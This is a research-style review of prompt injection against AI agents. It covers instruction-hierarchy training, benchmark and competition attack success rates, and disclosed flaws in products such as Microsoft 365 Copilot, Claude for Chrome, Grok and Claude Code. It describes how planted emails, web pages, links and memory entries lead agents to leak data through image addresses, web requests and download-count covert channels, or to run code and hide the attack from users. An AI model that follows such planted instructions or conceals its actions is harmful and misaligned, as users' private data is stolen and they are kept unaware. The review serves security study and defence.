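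Read literally, the procedure requires the assistant to comply with a stranger's emailed request for a contract if neither the developer nor the owner has mentioned contracts. The request doesn't conflict with any of their instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* avoids this by giving tool outputs no authority by default, but a model trained only on explicit conflicts won't necessarily learn that default.

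The training is hard to set up. A model may break a rule because the task is difficult, or it may learn to exploit weaknesses in whatever judges its answers or to refuse everything. Guo and colleagues therefore used easy rules that a short program can check, such as including a certain word in the answer. An attacking model writes a lower-ranked message meant to make the trained model break the rule, tests it, and revises it up to a fixed limit. The trained model earns a reward when the program finds that it followed the rule. Some tasks contain harmless requests that only look forbidden, and refusing them counts as a failure.

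The researchers trained GPT-5 Mini this way, and its average score for following the higher-ranked instruction rose from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 benchmarks. The share of prompt injections it resisted rose from 44% to 100% on a fixed internal OpenAI set, but only from 88% to 91% on CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark. People the researchers paid to keep revising their attacks still beat the trained model on 11.7% of tasks, compared with 36.2% for the original, and their success rate per attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4%. Guo and colleagues also trained an attacking model against the improved model, whose weights they kept fixed, and the attacker's success rate climbed during training. In ordinary use, the improved model's score for user preference was slightly lower than the original's, at 0.40 compared with 0.46.

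*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) uses conflicts in which two messages each tell the model to transform the other. For example, the system message tells the model to put the user's message inside a pair of tags, while the user's message tells it to swap the upper and lower case in the system message. The model has to decide which message is the instruction and which is the data. Two models trained to prefer the response that follows the system message improved on four benchmarks, including on kinds of conflict that weren't in their training data. This training comes close to addressing the underlying problem of telling instructions from data, but its examples set system messages against user messages, and an agent needs to make the same decision about tool outputs.

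Benchmarks may not reveal whether the skill carries over. According to *IH-Benchmark* (2026), an earlier test, IHEval, includes tool outputs but supplies the tool calls and results in advance, so the model never chooses a tool or changes anything by using one. Training on more injection attacks does not always help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported in November that it had left agents easier to hijack, and warned that a large collection may contain the same attack many times.

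### The dispute over permanence

In December 2025, David C wrote that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. He argued that training, detection and marking text as data all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't make one. He suggested that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. Two weeks later, OpenAI compared prompt injection to online scams and said it was unlikely ever to be fully "solved", though the company predicted it could keep reducing the real-world risk. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel, a researcher at the security organisation OWASP, still described prompt injection as an "unresolved problem", according to *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026).

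Others saw the 2026 results as a practical solution, or close to one. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* refers to an Anthropic test in which no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. That result depended on two safeguards outside the model, and without them the attack success rate was 3.7%. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

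Willison, who has warned about these attacks for years, also thinks the training is working. In a public challenge he describes, about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts to get an email assistant running on the earlier Opus 4.6 to reveal a secret, and none succeeded. He still advises against using agents where an injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more skilled attacker might get through. Anthropic likewise wrote of Opus 4.5 that a 1% attack success rate "still represents meaningful risk".

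Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, holds that prevention is impossible in general but that developers are getting much better at it in specific cases. One reader objected that the paper behind the impossibility claim was about jailbreaks, and that other architectures might escape the problem. The objection seems fair in that the impossibility may not be permanent, since the formal argument depends heavily on current designs. Schneier's two statements are still compatible, and so, largely, are the two sides of the dispute. David C is talking about guarantees, and a low attack success rate can be useful without providing one. An owner might reasonably accept a small risk of a misleading summary but refuse the same risk of losing every client file.

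The remaining risk is less familiar than the comparison with scams suggests. A scam that fools one employee may fail on the next, but many customers use the same model, so an attack that works against one customer may work against others. Another of Schneier's readers, Clive Robinson, points out that a successful attack will keep working until the developer changes the model's weights. OpenAI tries to shorten that period by having its automated attacker look for new attacks before outsiders find them, then retraining the agent on the ones that succeed. The automated attacker has access to private reasoning that outsiders can't see.

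## What controlled tests have measured

To test whether retraining on newly found attacks has made a model harder to attack, researchers usually simulate a task, plant hostile text in something the agent will read, and count how often the agent does what the attacker wanted. Because they control the task and the attacks, they can give every model the same test. But the result depends heavily on which attacks they choose and how many attempts they allow. Published attack success rates for one model, Claude Opus 5, range from 0.2% to 91%, all without any safeguard aimed specifically at prompt injection.

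### Fixed benchmarks and how they wore out

Early tests paired a fixed set of tasks with a fixed set of attacks. InjecAgent, from 2024, grouped its attacks by intended harm. In a later study using AgentDojo, also from 2024, injections extracted personal data that an agent had encountered during its work about 20% of the time. Triedman and colleagues got multi-agent systems to run malicious code in 58–90% of trials.

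The rates from these tests are not directly comparable because they count different outcomes. The 86% for WASP, the web-agent benchmark, includes agents that only began to follow the attacker, while the 20% in the data-leak study counts only completed leaks. The tests also used models that developers have since replaced.

A fixed benchmark becomes less useful once its attacks are public, because developers can train models against them. A low attack success rate may then mean only that the attacks are old. GPT-5.2, for example, resisted the public AgentDojo attacks far better than the new ones that Choi and colleagues wrote. Dziemian and colleagues criticize security benchmarks in general for still using attacks written for earlier generations of models.

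Attack success rates also bunch together near zero, and the benchmark then can't separate a good model from a slightly better one. Anthropic stopped using Agent Red Teaming, a benchmark built from an earlier public competition, for this reason. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports safety tests of a model.)

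### The Gray Swan competition

Adaptive attackers are harder to prepare for than a published list of attacks. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for security weaknesses, therefore ran the public attack competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, with $40,000 in prizes. The UK's AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored it and helped design the scenarios, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper, so these companies helped test their own models. Gray Swan hid the models' names from the entrants, which made it harder to single out a particular company.

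Each scenario began partway through a job a user had given the agent. The entrant wrote the text for one place an outsider could plausibly control, such as an email, a code comment or a web advert, and the agent then continued working. The harmful action was always closely related to the job. For example, the entrant might have to get an agent that was fixing a bug to insert a security hole into the same code.

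464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts succeeded, or about 3.2%. The rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rates were much higher when counted by scenario. In the 37 scenarios outside a four-scenario trial round, entrants found at least one working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13, or 35%, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

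Successful attacks also continued at a fairly steady rate throughout the competition. Duplicate attacks didn't count, so if each model had only had a few weak points, entrants would have run out of them and the rate would have fallen.

The results differed by type of agent:

| Type of agent | Scenarios | Attack success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Calls tools directly, as an email assistant does | 18 | 4.82% |
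| Operates a screen with mouse and keyboard | 8 | 3.13% |
| Writes and runs code | 15 | 2.51% |

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that coding agents did best because the coding scenarios came from real transcripts and may have resembled the models' safety training. The paper's margins of error for these rates are narrow because the number of attempts was huge. But only eight scenarios tested agents that operate a screen, and a different eight could easily have changed the ranking. Individual models also departed from the ranking. Opus 4.5 was more vulnerable when operating a screen (1.1%) than when calling tools (0.6%), and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 16.2% on screens.

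### The effect of requiring concealment

In nearly all scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and the attack stayed hidden from the user. A program checked the action, and a separate judge scored the agent's final answer from 0 to 10 on how well it concealed the attack. The answer had to score above 7 on every criterion. The researchers took that threshold from earlier competitions and did not tune it on this one.

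This requirement lowers the published rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the check on the final answer, which gives the published 8.5%. Only 23.7% of Opus 4.5's harmful actions passed the second check, so it must have carried out the harmful action in about 2% of attempts, four times its published rate. The higher figures are more useful for judging how often data gets out, because they include thefts that the assistant then admits to.

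Among the three Claude models, the ones that were harder to attack were also less likely to hide an attack that worked. Of Amazon's two models, however, the newer one was harder to attack overall but hid successful attacks more often. A developer may therefore need to train for honest reporting separately from resistance to attacks.

### In what sense the rates are an upper bound

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable these agents are within a single turn, meaning one user request and the agent's work on it. Entrants could read the whole conversation before they wrote their attack. They knew the exact tool call they had to cause, including its arguments, and could see which tools the agent had already used. A stranger emailing a small firm would have none of this information and would have to guess what the owner might ask for, what the assistant can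 do and what the files are called.

That argument is convincing for real-world frequencies, but a skilled attacker with the same information could exceed these rates. They average over everyone who entered, including beginners, and a small number of skilled people produced a disproportionate share of the successes. The count also omits successful attempts that entrants never submitted for judging. Entrants couldn't build up an attack over several exchanges, as real attackers sometimes do. However, most of the models ran with "thinking" switched off, so they didn't reason privately before acting, which may have made them easier to attack than the products people use.

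The paper also warns against treating the rates as measures of security in deployment, since entrants spread their effort unevenly over models and scenarios. The ranking of models seems more reliable than the rates, because most models faced a similar number of attackers (130–160) and the order stayed much the same throughout the competition.

### Whether an attack on one model works on another

To test how well attacks transfer between models, the researchers reran 2,679 successful ones on all 13 models and two others. Of these attacks, 2.5% worked against Opus 4.5 and 53% against Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba. These rates are higher than in the competition because every attack had already worked on at least one model.

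The 44 attacks in the set that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, while none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues infer that attacks which overcome strong safety training exploit something basic in how models follow instructions. A simpler explanation fits the results equally well. An attack has to be unusually good to beat the hardest target, and will then beat easier ones too. Entrants could also adapt what had worked on one model for use on another, which would make attacks look more transferable than they are.

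A group of 63 nearly identical attacks provides better evidence of a shared weakness. Between them, they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models from several companies. The researchers published only a small set of attacks, which had worked on Qwen and failed on every closed model, and gave each developer the attacks on its own models.

Attacks that had succeeded against a model did not always work when repeated on the same model. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the repeats succeeded. An attack's success therefore depends partly on chance even when the test stays the same, so a single failed attempt is weak evidence that a model is safe from that text.

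In the competition, a model's general ability was only weakly related to how well it resisted attacks. Across the 13 models, the correlation between attack success rate and score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, was −0.31, which could easily be chance with so few models (*p* = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored around 85% on the science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude family, the more capable models resisted better, with attack success rates of 0.5%, 1.0% and 1.3% from most to least capable. The developer's training methods seem to matter more than general ability.

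### The follow-up benchmark

Gray Swan and its partners have since turned attacks from competitions into a benchmark, which they update with attacks from new competitions. The version in Anthropic's July 2026 card for Opus 5 had 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on many models. The benchmark measures the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in a given number of attempts.

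Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15. Within 15 attempts, the success rate was 2.6% against Claude Mythos 5, 5.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against Sonnet 5. Among models from companies other than Anthropic, Muse Spark had the lowest success rate, at 16.5%. For the three variants of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the rates were 20.0% for Sol, the most capable, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. Sol's rate was only slightly lower than the 20.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. A single attempt on Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, compared with 2.0% for 15 attempts on Opus 5.

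Anthropic had a commercial interest in this comparison with its competitors, but one part of the set-up favoured them. It ran its own models without added safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some. The attacks came from a competition, so a model that entrants had attacked directly will look worse than one released later, because some of the attacks were written for it. Anthropic notes this for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the same reason, a new model's low score shows how well it resists attacks aimed at other models. Earlier cards had included results from a programme in which people attacked the latest Claude model itself, but Anthropic was still setting that up for Opus 5 when it released the model.

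### What repeated attempts add

If attempts on GPT-5.6 Sol were independent, each with a 3.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be

1 − (1 − 0.031)¹⁵ ≈ 38%

The measured rate on the benchmark was 20.0%. The most likely reason for the gap is that attacks succeed repeatedly in some scenarios and fail in others. For instance, if 14% of attempts succeeded in 22% of scenarios and none succeeded in the rest, the success rate would be 3.1% for one attempt and about 20% for 15. The real distribution is surely more complicated, but it must be uneven in roughly this way.

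Anthropic had an automated attacker test Opus 5 in 14 scenarios where the agent operates a screen, with 200 attempts at each. The attacker succeeded in about 15 of the 2,800 attempts, or 0.54%. That average describes none of the scenarios well, because the attacker succeeded about 7.5% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 13.

VentureBeat reports a similar result from an earlier Anthropic system card, published in February 2026. In one test without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt at least one attack had succeeded against 78.6% of targets. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding within 25 attempts, but about a fifth of the targets withstood all 200.

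Clustering means that more attempts add less risk than the simple formula predicts, because an attacker who has chosen a well-defended task may never succeed. But it also means that a low average may hide the one task at which the agent is easy to hijack. Clustering also affects attacks on many people at once. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim. If those inboxes belong to customers of the same product with similar tasks, the email will tend to work on many of them or on hardly any.

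### When tests disagree

Mythos 5 did very well on the July benchmark, where attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.6% of cases. Its system card also reported the best result yet on an external Gray Swan benchmark. But in Anthropic's own browser test, attacks by professional testers succeeded against Mythos 5 in 29.7% of attempts, and at least once in 71 of 129 scenarios. Sonnet 5 ranked below Mythos 5 on the July benchmark but well above it in the browser test, where only 0.93% of attempts succeeded.

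The benchmark covers coding, calling tools and operating a screen, while the browser test uses web pages that the agent reads or sees as screenshots. The browser environments were also selected so that the agent always encountered the attack. Without that guarantee, a model that rarely reaches the hostile text will look robust. Neither difference explains why Sonnet 5 does so much better than a more capable model, and the cards give no reason.

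Even the same model can score differently on what is nominally the same test. The table below gives Opus 5's results from the two cards, all with thinking on and without safeguards against injection. Brackets show how many scenarios had at least one success.

| Test | Who ran it | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition attacks, one attempt | Anthropic in July, Gray Swan in September | 0.2% | 0.4% |
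| Competition attacks, within 15 attempts | Anthropic in July, Gray Swan in September | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Coding, older automated attacker | Gray Swan | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 2.68% (27 of 40) |
| Coding, newer automated attacker | Gray Swan | not used | 90.93% (40 of 40) |
| Operating a screen, automated attacker | Gray Swan | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.18% (1 of 14) |
| Web browsing, attacks by professional testers | Anthropic | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 2.09% (7 of 110) |

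On the competition attacks, the attack success rate within 15 attempts more than doubled in about six weeks. Anthropic had stopped reporting results for some older models that entrants had attacked directly, which allowed it to include nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. On this larger version, Fable 5.1 had a success rate of 1.0%, the lowest of any model. The lowest rate for another company's model was 9.2%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Nearly all of Fable 5.1's failures came when it operated a screen, where attackers had a 4.1% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in scenarios with ordinary tools.

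In the September tests, some answers also came from a different model than the one being tested. Anthropic's products filter requests about cyberattacks or biological weapons, and when a filter is triggered, an older model may answer instead of the one the user chose. By September Anthropic had tightened its security rules for external testing and required outside testers to leave these filters on, so the results include answers from the replacement models, as users' sessions do. In the coding test with the older attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, and the attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts. No attack succeeded among the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A filter meant to prevent one kind of harm had thus replaced a model with one less resistant to these attacks. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact.

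The zero out of 369 covers only the requests that reached Fable 5.1 without setting off the filter. These were not a random sample of what the attacker tried, and they may have contained weaker or different attacks.

Gray Swan also corrected an error in earlier cards, where some runs it had labelled "without thinking" had used thinking. With the setting fixed, the attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in 3.57% of attempts when the model operated a screen without thinking, compared with 0.18% when it could think first. Thinking seems to help there, but results were mixed against the newer coding attacker. With thinking, that attacker's success rate rose from 84.94% to 90.93% for Opus 5 and fell from 40.30% to 19.47% for Sonnet 5.

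### A stronger automated attacker

The automated attacker in these tests is Shade, a Gray Swan tool that improves its attacks using search, reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for success) and advice from human testers. Gray Swan trained the older version on the 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then used it unchanged on newer models. For the September card, Gray Swan trained a new version for longer and on a wider range of attacks.

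The new version raised the success rate against Opus 5 from 2.68% to 90.93% and succeeded at least once in every scenario. It succeeded in 86.87% of attempts against Fable 5, 56.87% against Fable 5.1 and 19.47% against Sonnet 5. These figures again include answers from the older replacement model. In the test of Fable 5.1, all the successes were against the replacement model, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. In the tests of Opus 5 and Fable 5, some of the successes were against the models themselves.

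Anthropic describes this as a stress test with a very permissive attacker. Gray Swan trained the new Shade on the same 40 scenarios used in the test and allowed it 200 attempts at each. It is reasonable not to expect 91% in practice, because real attackers usually don't know the exact task or set-up they face, and many failed attempts raise the chance that someone notices.

Still, the new result shows that the July figures depended on the attacker as well as the model. Opus 5 had not changed between the cards, and the two September runs differ only in the attacker, so the older attacker's low success rate largely reflected its own limits. The same may be true of any low rate from an attacker whose skill nobody has measured separately, including the 0.5% for Opus 4.5 in the public competition.

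### OpenAI's tests and GPT-Red

OpenAI trained its automated attacker, GPT-Red, through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other, and rewarded it for finding attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports results from an August 2026 update to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6. The card separates direct injection, in which a user tries to override instructions that rank above their own, from indirect injection. GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded about 0.05% of the time against Sol. In OpenAI's indirect tests, the average attack success rate was 3.77%, about 75 times as high. The gap is consistent with the difficulty models have deciding which parts of a tool output to act on.

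The two smaller variants did slightly better than Sol in OpenAI's indirect tests, with 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. On Gray Swan's July benchmark the order was reversed. Luna was the weakest of the three, and attackers were more than twice as likely to succeed against it within 15 attempts as against Sol. The differences in OpenAI's test are less than one percentage point, so its ranking deserves less weight.

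*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports figures OpenAI gave in October for a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, which was 99.99% robust against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones. The second figure implies that 2.87% of indirect attacks succeeded, compared with 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That would be a modest improvement if the attacks were equally strong. But a developer that keeps training its attacker may be giving each new model a harder test, in which case even an unchanged score would be progress.

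### Who has a reason to want which result

Most of the recent figures come from developers testing their own models or from Gray Swan working with them. Developers' access lets them switch off safeguards, see a model's private reasoning and run thousands of attempts, but they also have an interest in reporting low attack success rates. Anthropic published the 90.93% figure and Gray Swan corrected its own error, which counts in their favour.

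Companies that sell protection against attacks have an interest in reporting high attack success rates. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests agents on long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, using attacks modelled on those the company has found in real products. PromptArmor advertises the highest attack success rates on leading models from every provider, and says it knows of no other benchmark that has succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. A high rate on these tasks would be useful to know about, because they are closer to how firms use agents than summarising a single email is. But PromptArmor has a reason to keep the attacks that work and discard the rest, because a high rate is the benchmark's selling point.

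All of these figures go out of date quickly because new models are released so often. By November Anthropic had replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2, whose system card again has a section on prompt injection (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). A firm that chose its email assistant based on the September results may already be running a different model. If it still uses the old one, attackers will have had longer to practise on it.

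## Weaknesses shown in real products

Vulnerability disclosures concern products that people already use with their own mail and files, whereas benchmarks test agents on simulated tasks. Typically, a researcher finds a flaw, reports it privately to the vendor, and publishes an account after the vendor fixes it or takes too long to do so. Such an account can prove that a flaw exists, but not how common such flaws are.

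### EchoLeak

In January 2025 Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, told Microsoft that an outsider could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending someone an email. Copilot answers an employee's questions using their mail, files and chats. Microsoft's injection classifier missed the attacker's email, and if Copilot used that email for an answer, it could follow the instructions in it and put private material into the address of an image. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the attack, describes how the image then loaded without the employee clicking anything, and how the request went through a Microsoft web address that the product already trusted.

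Aim's researchers called this Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw the first zero-click AI vulnerability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Its main novelty was that the user didn't have to click anything. Willison (2025) wrote that a dozen products had already leaked private data through links in a similar way.

Microsoft finished its fix in May 2025, and Aim published its findings in June under CVE-2025-32711, the flaw's number in a public list of software flaws. Aim rated its severity 9.3 out of 10. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that, according to Microsoft, nobody had exploited the flaw and customers didn't need to do anything. The subtitle of *EchoLeak* calls it a "real-world" exploit because it affected a real product. The study's timeline records no use by criminals.

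### Claude in the browser and in chat

In *AI agent security*, written for the news site The Next Web, Constantin (2026) collected four disclosures made over about ten days in July 2026 and argued that they shared one flaw. The security company Adversa AI lists their subjects as Claude for Chrome, ChatGPT's connectors to other services, poisoned memory and browser extensions.

Claude for Chrome is an Anthropic browser extension that lets Claude act on websites where the user is logged in. The company Manifold Security found that another extension, if it could run scripts on Claude's website, could fake a user's click to start one of nine built-in tasks. Three of these tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc and calendar. The attacker couldn't write new instructions because Anthropic had blocked this in May in response to ClaudeBleed, an earlier flaw found by the company LayerX.

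This attack works only if the user has installed a malicious extension. The user must also approve the task, unless they have switched on "Act without asking". Manifold showed that an outsider could make the agent read private data, but the detailed coverage in The Hacker News (2026) does not describe any way for that data to reach the attacker.

Manifold classed the flaw as indirect prompt injection. That stretches the term, since Anthropic wrote the instructions and the attacker only chose among them. LayerX's description of ClaudeBleed as a "confused deputy" fits better. Because the mistake was in the extension's code, the attack worked whichever Claude model the user had selected. Anthropic's browser tests of Opus 5 would not have revealed it, however well the model resisted hostile web pages. Constantin's phrase "same flaw" is only loosely accurate, in that these products act with a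 user's authority and don't reliably check who is asking.

Manifold reported the forged click on May 21, along with a second weakness that could remove the approval step, though outsiders had no direct way to reach it. Anthropic acknowledged both reports the next day and then closed them. It said the ClaudeBleed report already covered the first problem and "remains open pending a complete fix". On the second, it argued that only the extension itself could skip the approval step, for tasks the user had already told it to run unattended. The Hacker News unpacked the version that Anthropic released on July 7 and found both weaknesses still there. Anthropic had released no patch by July 14. In late August it took the extension out of beta on all paid plans, according to GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026).

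The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) describes a September demonstration of a browser extension attack on five browser products, including Claude. Some versions of the attack could reach files and sensors. In November, Weizman showed in *ThisBash Escape* that an extension could run code on a user's computer through Claude Dispatch, a feature for sending tasks from a phone or browser to Claude on a computer. The extension could also run code on a second computer signed in to the same account, so a malicious extension at home could reach a work laptop. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman argues that other Claude features have the same design.

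Another July disclosure involved ordinary Claude chat, which remembers past conversations and can open web pages. Anthropic had allowed Claude to open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, so that an attacker couldn't get it to make up a new address containing private data. But Claude could also follow links on a page it had already opened, and Ayush Paul used such links to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped Claude from following them. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic paid Paul no reward because it said its own staff had already found the problem.

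### Grok and Copilot in August

In August, the security company Adversa AI disclosed an attack that leaks private data from Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's xAI. SC Media credits the attack to Rony Utevsky, an Adversa researcher. A user asked Grok to summarise a web page that contained hostile instructions. Grok's safeguards missed them, and without any further action from the user, Grok opened an outside web address containing the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and prompts from the conversation.

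Gridinsoft's *Grok Cryptographic Context Injection Could Leak Chat History* says that this was a controlled demonstration and exposed only the current conversation. Adversa had reported the leak to xAI on June 3 and could still reproduce it on August 19, and xAI had not publicly confirmed a fix. In 2024, xAI closed a set of earlier reports about Grok as "Informational", according to a researcher whom Willison quotes.

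Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), published two days before the news about Grok, describes a leak in Microsoft's Copilot Personal. UNU, the United Nations University, says the attack chain didn't affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business product, although SC Media placed the flaw there. The error is understandable because Varonis had disclosed a similar flaw in June, SearchLeak, that did affect Microsoft 365 Copilot.

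In the CoSnitch attack, the victim clicked a link to Microsoft's own site. The link contained a prompt, which Copilot ran immediately as if the victim had typed it. Copilot could then read any accounts the victim had connected, such as Gmail, Google Drive and a calendar. In one test it retrieved an email containing a password. Copilot sent the data out by opening a web address that contained it. Training a model to distrust tool outputs wouldn't stop this attack, because the hostile text arrives as user input.

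Varonis also found that a web page could add instructions to Copilot's long-term memory when a user asked for a summary of the page. These instructions would affect every later conversation, even after a password change, until the user found and deleted them in the memory settings, which few people open.

Varonis reported the flaws in December 2025, and Microsoft released patches on August 18, 2026. Users were exposed for at least eight months, though attackers would have had to find the flaws on their own as long as Varonis kept the details private. Varonis had learned of the undocumented link feature from a Copilot response that explained why such an attack was impossible.

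### Coding agents

Coding agents often read files written by strangers and have access to valuable secrets. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could open any page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, without asking the user. Anthropic had approved the whole site in advance, including pages that anyone can create. Hostile text in a project could therefore get the agent to send requests to an attacker's pages there. Those requests could include data from local files and environment variables, which are settings that often contain passwords and access keys.

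Wiz's *CVE-2026-54316* explains that the information leaked through the site's download counts, a practical example of a covert channel, so the attacker didn't need to receive a file. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), classes the mistake as an overly permissive list of allowed inputs. The flaw affected versions from 0.2.54 until Anthropic fixed it in 2.1.163, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), an entry in an open vulnerability database. The entry's severity score of 6.0 out of 10 assumes that the user does nothing beyond ordinary use of the agent.

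A researcher known as novee reported the flaw through HackerOne, a platform companies use to receive such reports. Anthropic patched it promptly and published an advisory on June 13, 2026. This case is better documented than the one in Claude for Chrome, for which The Hacker News found neither a CVE number nor an advisory in mid-July.

An attack on a coding agent can also do harm without taking any data at first. Smith's *AWS Kiro Flaw Turned Hidden Web Text Into Code Execution* describes research by Kodem Security and Intezer on Kiro, Amazon's coding tool. Hidden text on a web page could get Kiro to change its own settings and run a program of the attacker's choice on the developer's computer without asking for approval. Amazon has fixed this. AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026), an advisory from Amazon's cloud division, covers a closely related weakness, fixed in version 0.11, in which Kiro could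 write to files that the computer runs automatically. An attacker who can run code doesn't need the agent's tools to extract data, because the attacker's program can usually make its own network connections.

### What the fixes removed

The table shows how each product met Willison's three conditions for data theft, and which of them the vendor's fix removed.

| Product | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out | Removed by the fix |
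|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | Mail, files and chats | Incoming email | An image that loaded automatically | Probably the way out |
| Claude for Chrome | Mail, documents and calendar | Partly: an outsider could choose a task but not write one | None shown | No fix by July 14, 2026 |
| Claude chat | Memories of past conversations | Web pages | Links on pages it had opened | The way out |
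| Grok | Profile details and the current conversation | A web page | Opening a web address | No public fix by August 19, 2026 |
| Copilot Personal (CoSnitch) | Connected mail, files and calendar | A prompt inside a link | Opening a web address | Not stated |
| Claude Code | Local files and environment variables | Text in a project | Requests to an approved site | The way out |

The entry for EchoLeak is inferred from the fact that Copilot would be of little use without an employee's mail and files. Microsoft may also have made the model or its classifier better at resisting the hostile text.

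Blocking one route for extracting data leaves the others open. Varonis found three flaws in Copilot products in 2026, each exploited through a single click on a link that looked legitimate. This suggests that Microsoft was fixing individual routes while the general weakness remained. Varonis may also have learned where to look, since a team that specialises in one product tends to find more flaws in it.

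The Claude chat case is more encouraging because Anthropic's original restriction had already blocked the obvious way to leak data, and Paul's attack extracted three short facts rather than the contents of a mailbox. A user's name and employer could still be useful to someone planning a scam.

### Disagreements about severity

Most of these reports include a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), but scorers have a lot of room for judgement, as with SearchLeak. That attack could take emails, login codes, meeting details and company files, according to Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), which calls the flaw critical. Microsoft scored it 6.5, or medium, because the victim had to click a link. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, or high, because it assumed the victim didn't have to do anything, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot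 Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026).

The attack did need a click, as Microsoft says, but the link led to a real microsoft.com address, so a careful employee would have had little reason to distrust it. The Next Web notes that tools for blocking phishing links were also unlikely to flag it. Microsoft rated the flaw "critical" on its own separate scale, so its two ratings imply different levels of severity.

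The risk from the forged click in Claude for Chrome depends on a user setting. Manifold scored it at 7.7 by default and 9.6 for users who had turned off approvals. UNU describes CoSnitch's score of 8.8 as critical, although the CVSS range for critical starts at 9.0.

None of these scores includes an attack success rate, so two flaws with the same score could differ greatly in how often an attack succeeds.

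Vendors also disagree with researchers about whether some weaknesses need fixing. Callahan, writing for the news site Forkast, reports that some vendors declined to patch a weakness that the security company Zenity demonstrated in August against five browser agents. A vendor may have a good reason to refuse, for instance if the only complete fix would remove the feature, but refusing leaves users with a risk they may not know about.

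### How much a case report can prove

A case report can establish that a particular version of a product had a flaw. A fix from the vendor is strong confirmation, because companies rarely repair something that works properly. The evidence for EchoLeak, CoSnitch and the Claude Code leak is very good by this standard. The evidence on Claude for Chrome is also good, since The Hacker News checked the code independently. The Grok case rests more heavily on Adversa's own demonstration, because xAI had not publicly confirmed anything.

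These reports can't show how often an attack would succeed. Varonis, for example, published screenshots of successful attacks but not the number of attempts. A single success proves that a flaw exists, but the attack might work every time or once in fifty tries.

They also don't show that anyone suffered harm. Microsoft said attackers had taken no user data through EchoLeak, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*, and Varonis saw no evidence that anyone had exploited CoSnitch. Microsoft's statement probably deserves more weight because the company runs the service and can examine its records. Varonis says CoSnitch's requests looked like Copilot's normal activity and the change to memory left no log entry that security tools would flag. If so, an outside company would probably have seen no evidence even of real attacks.

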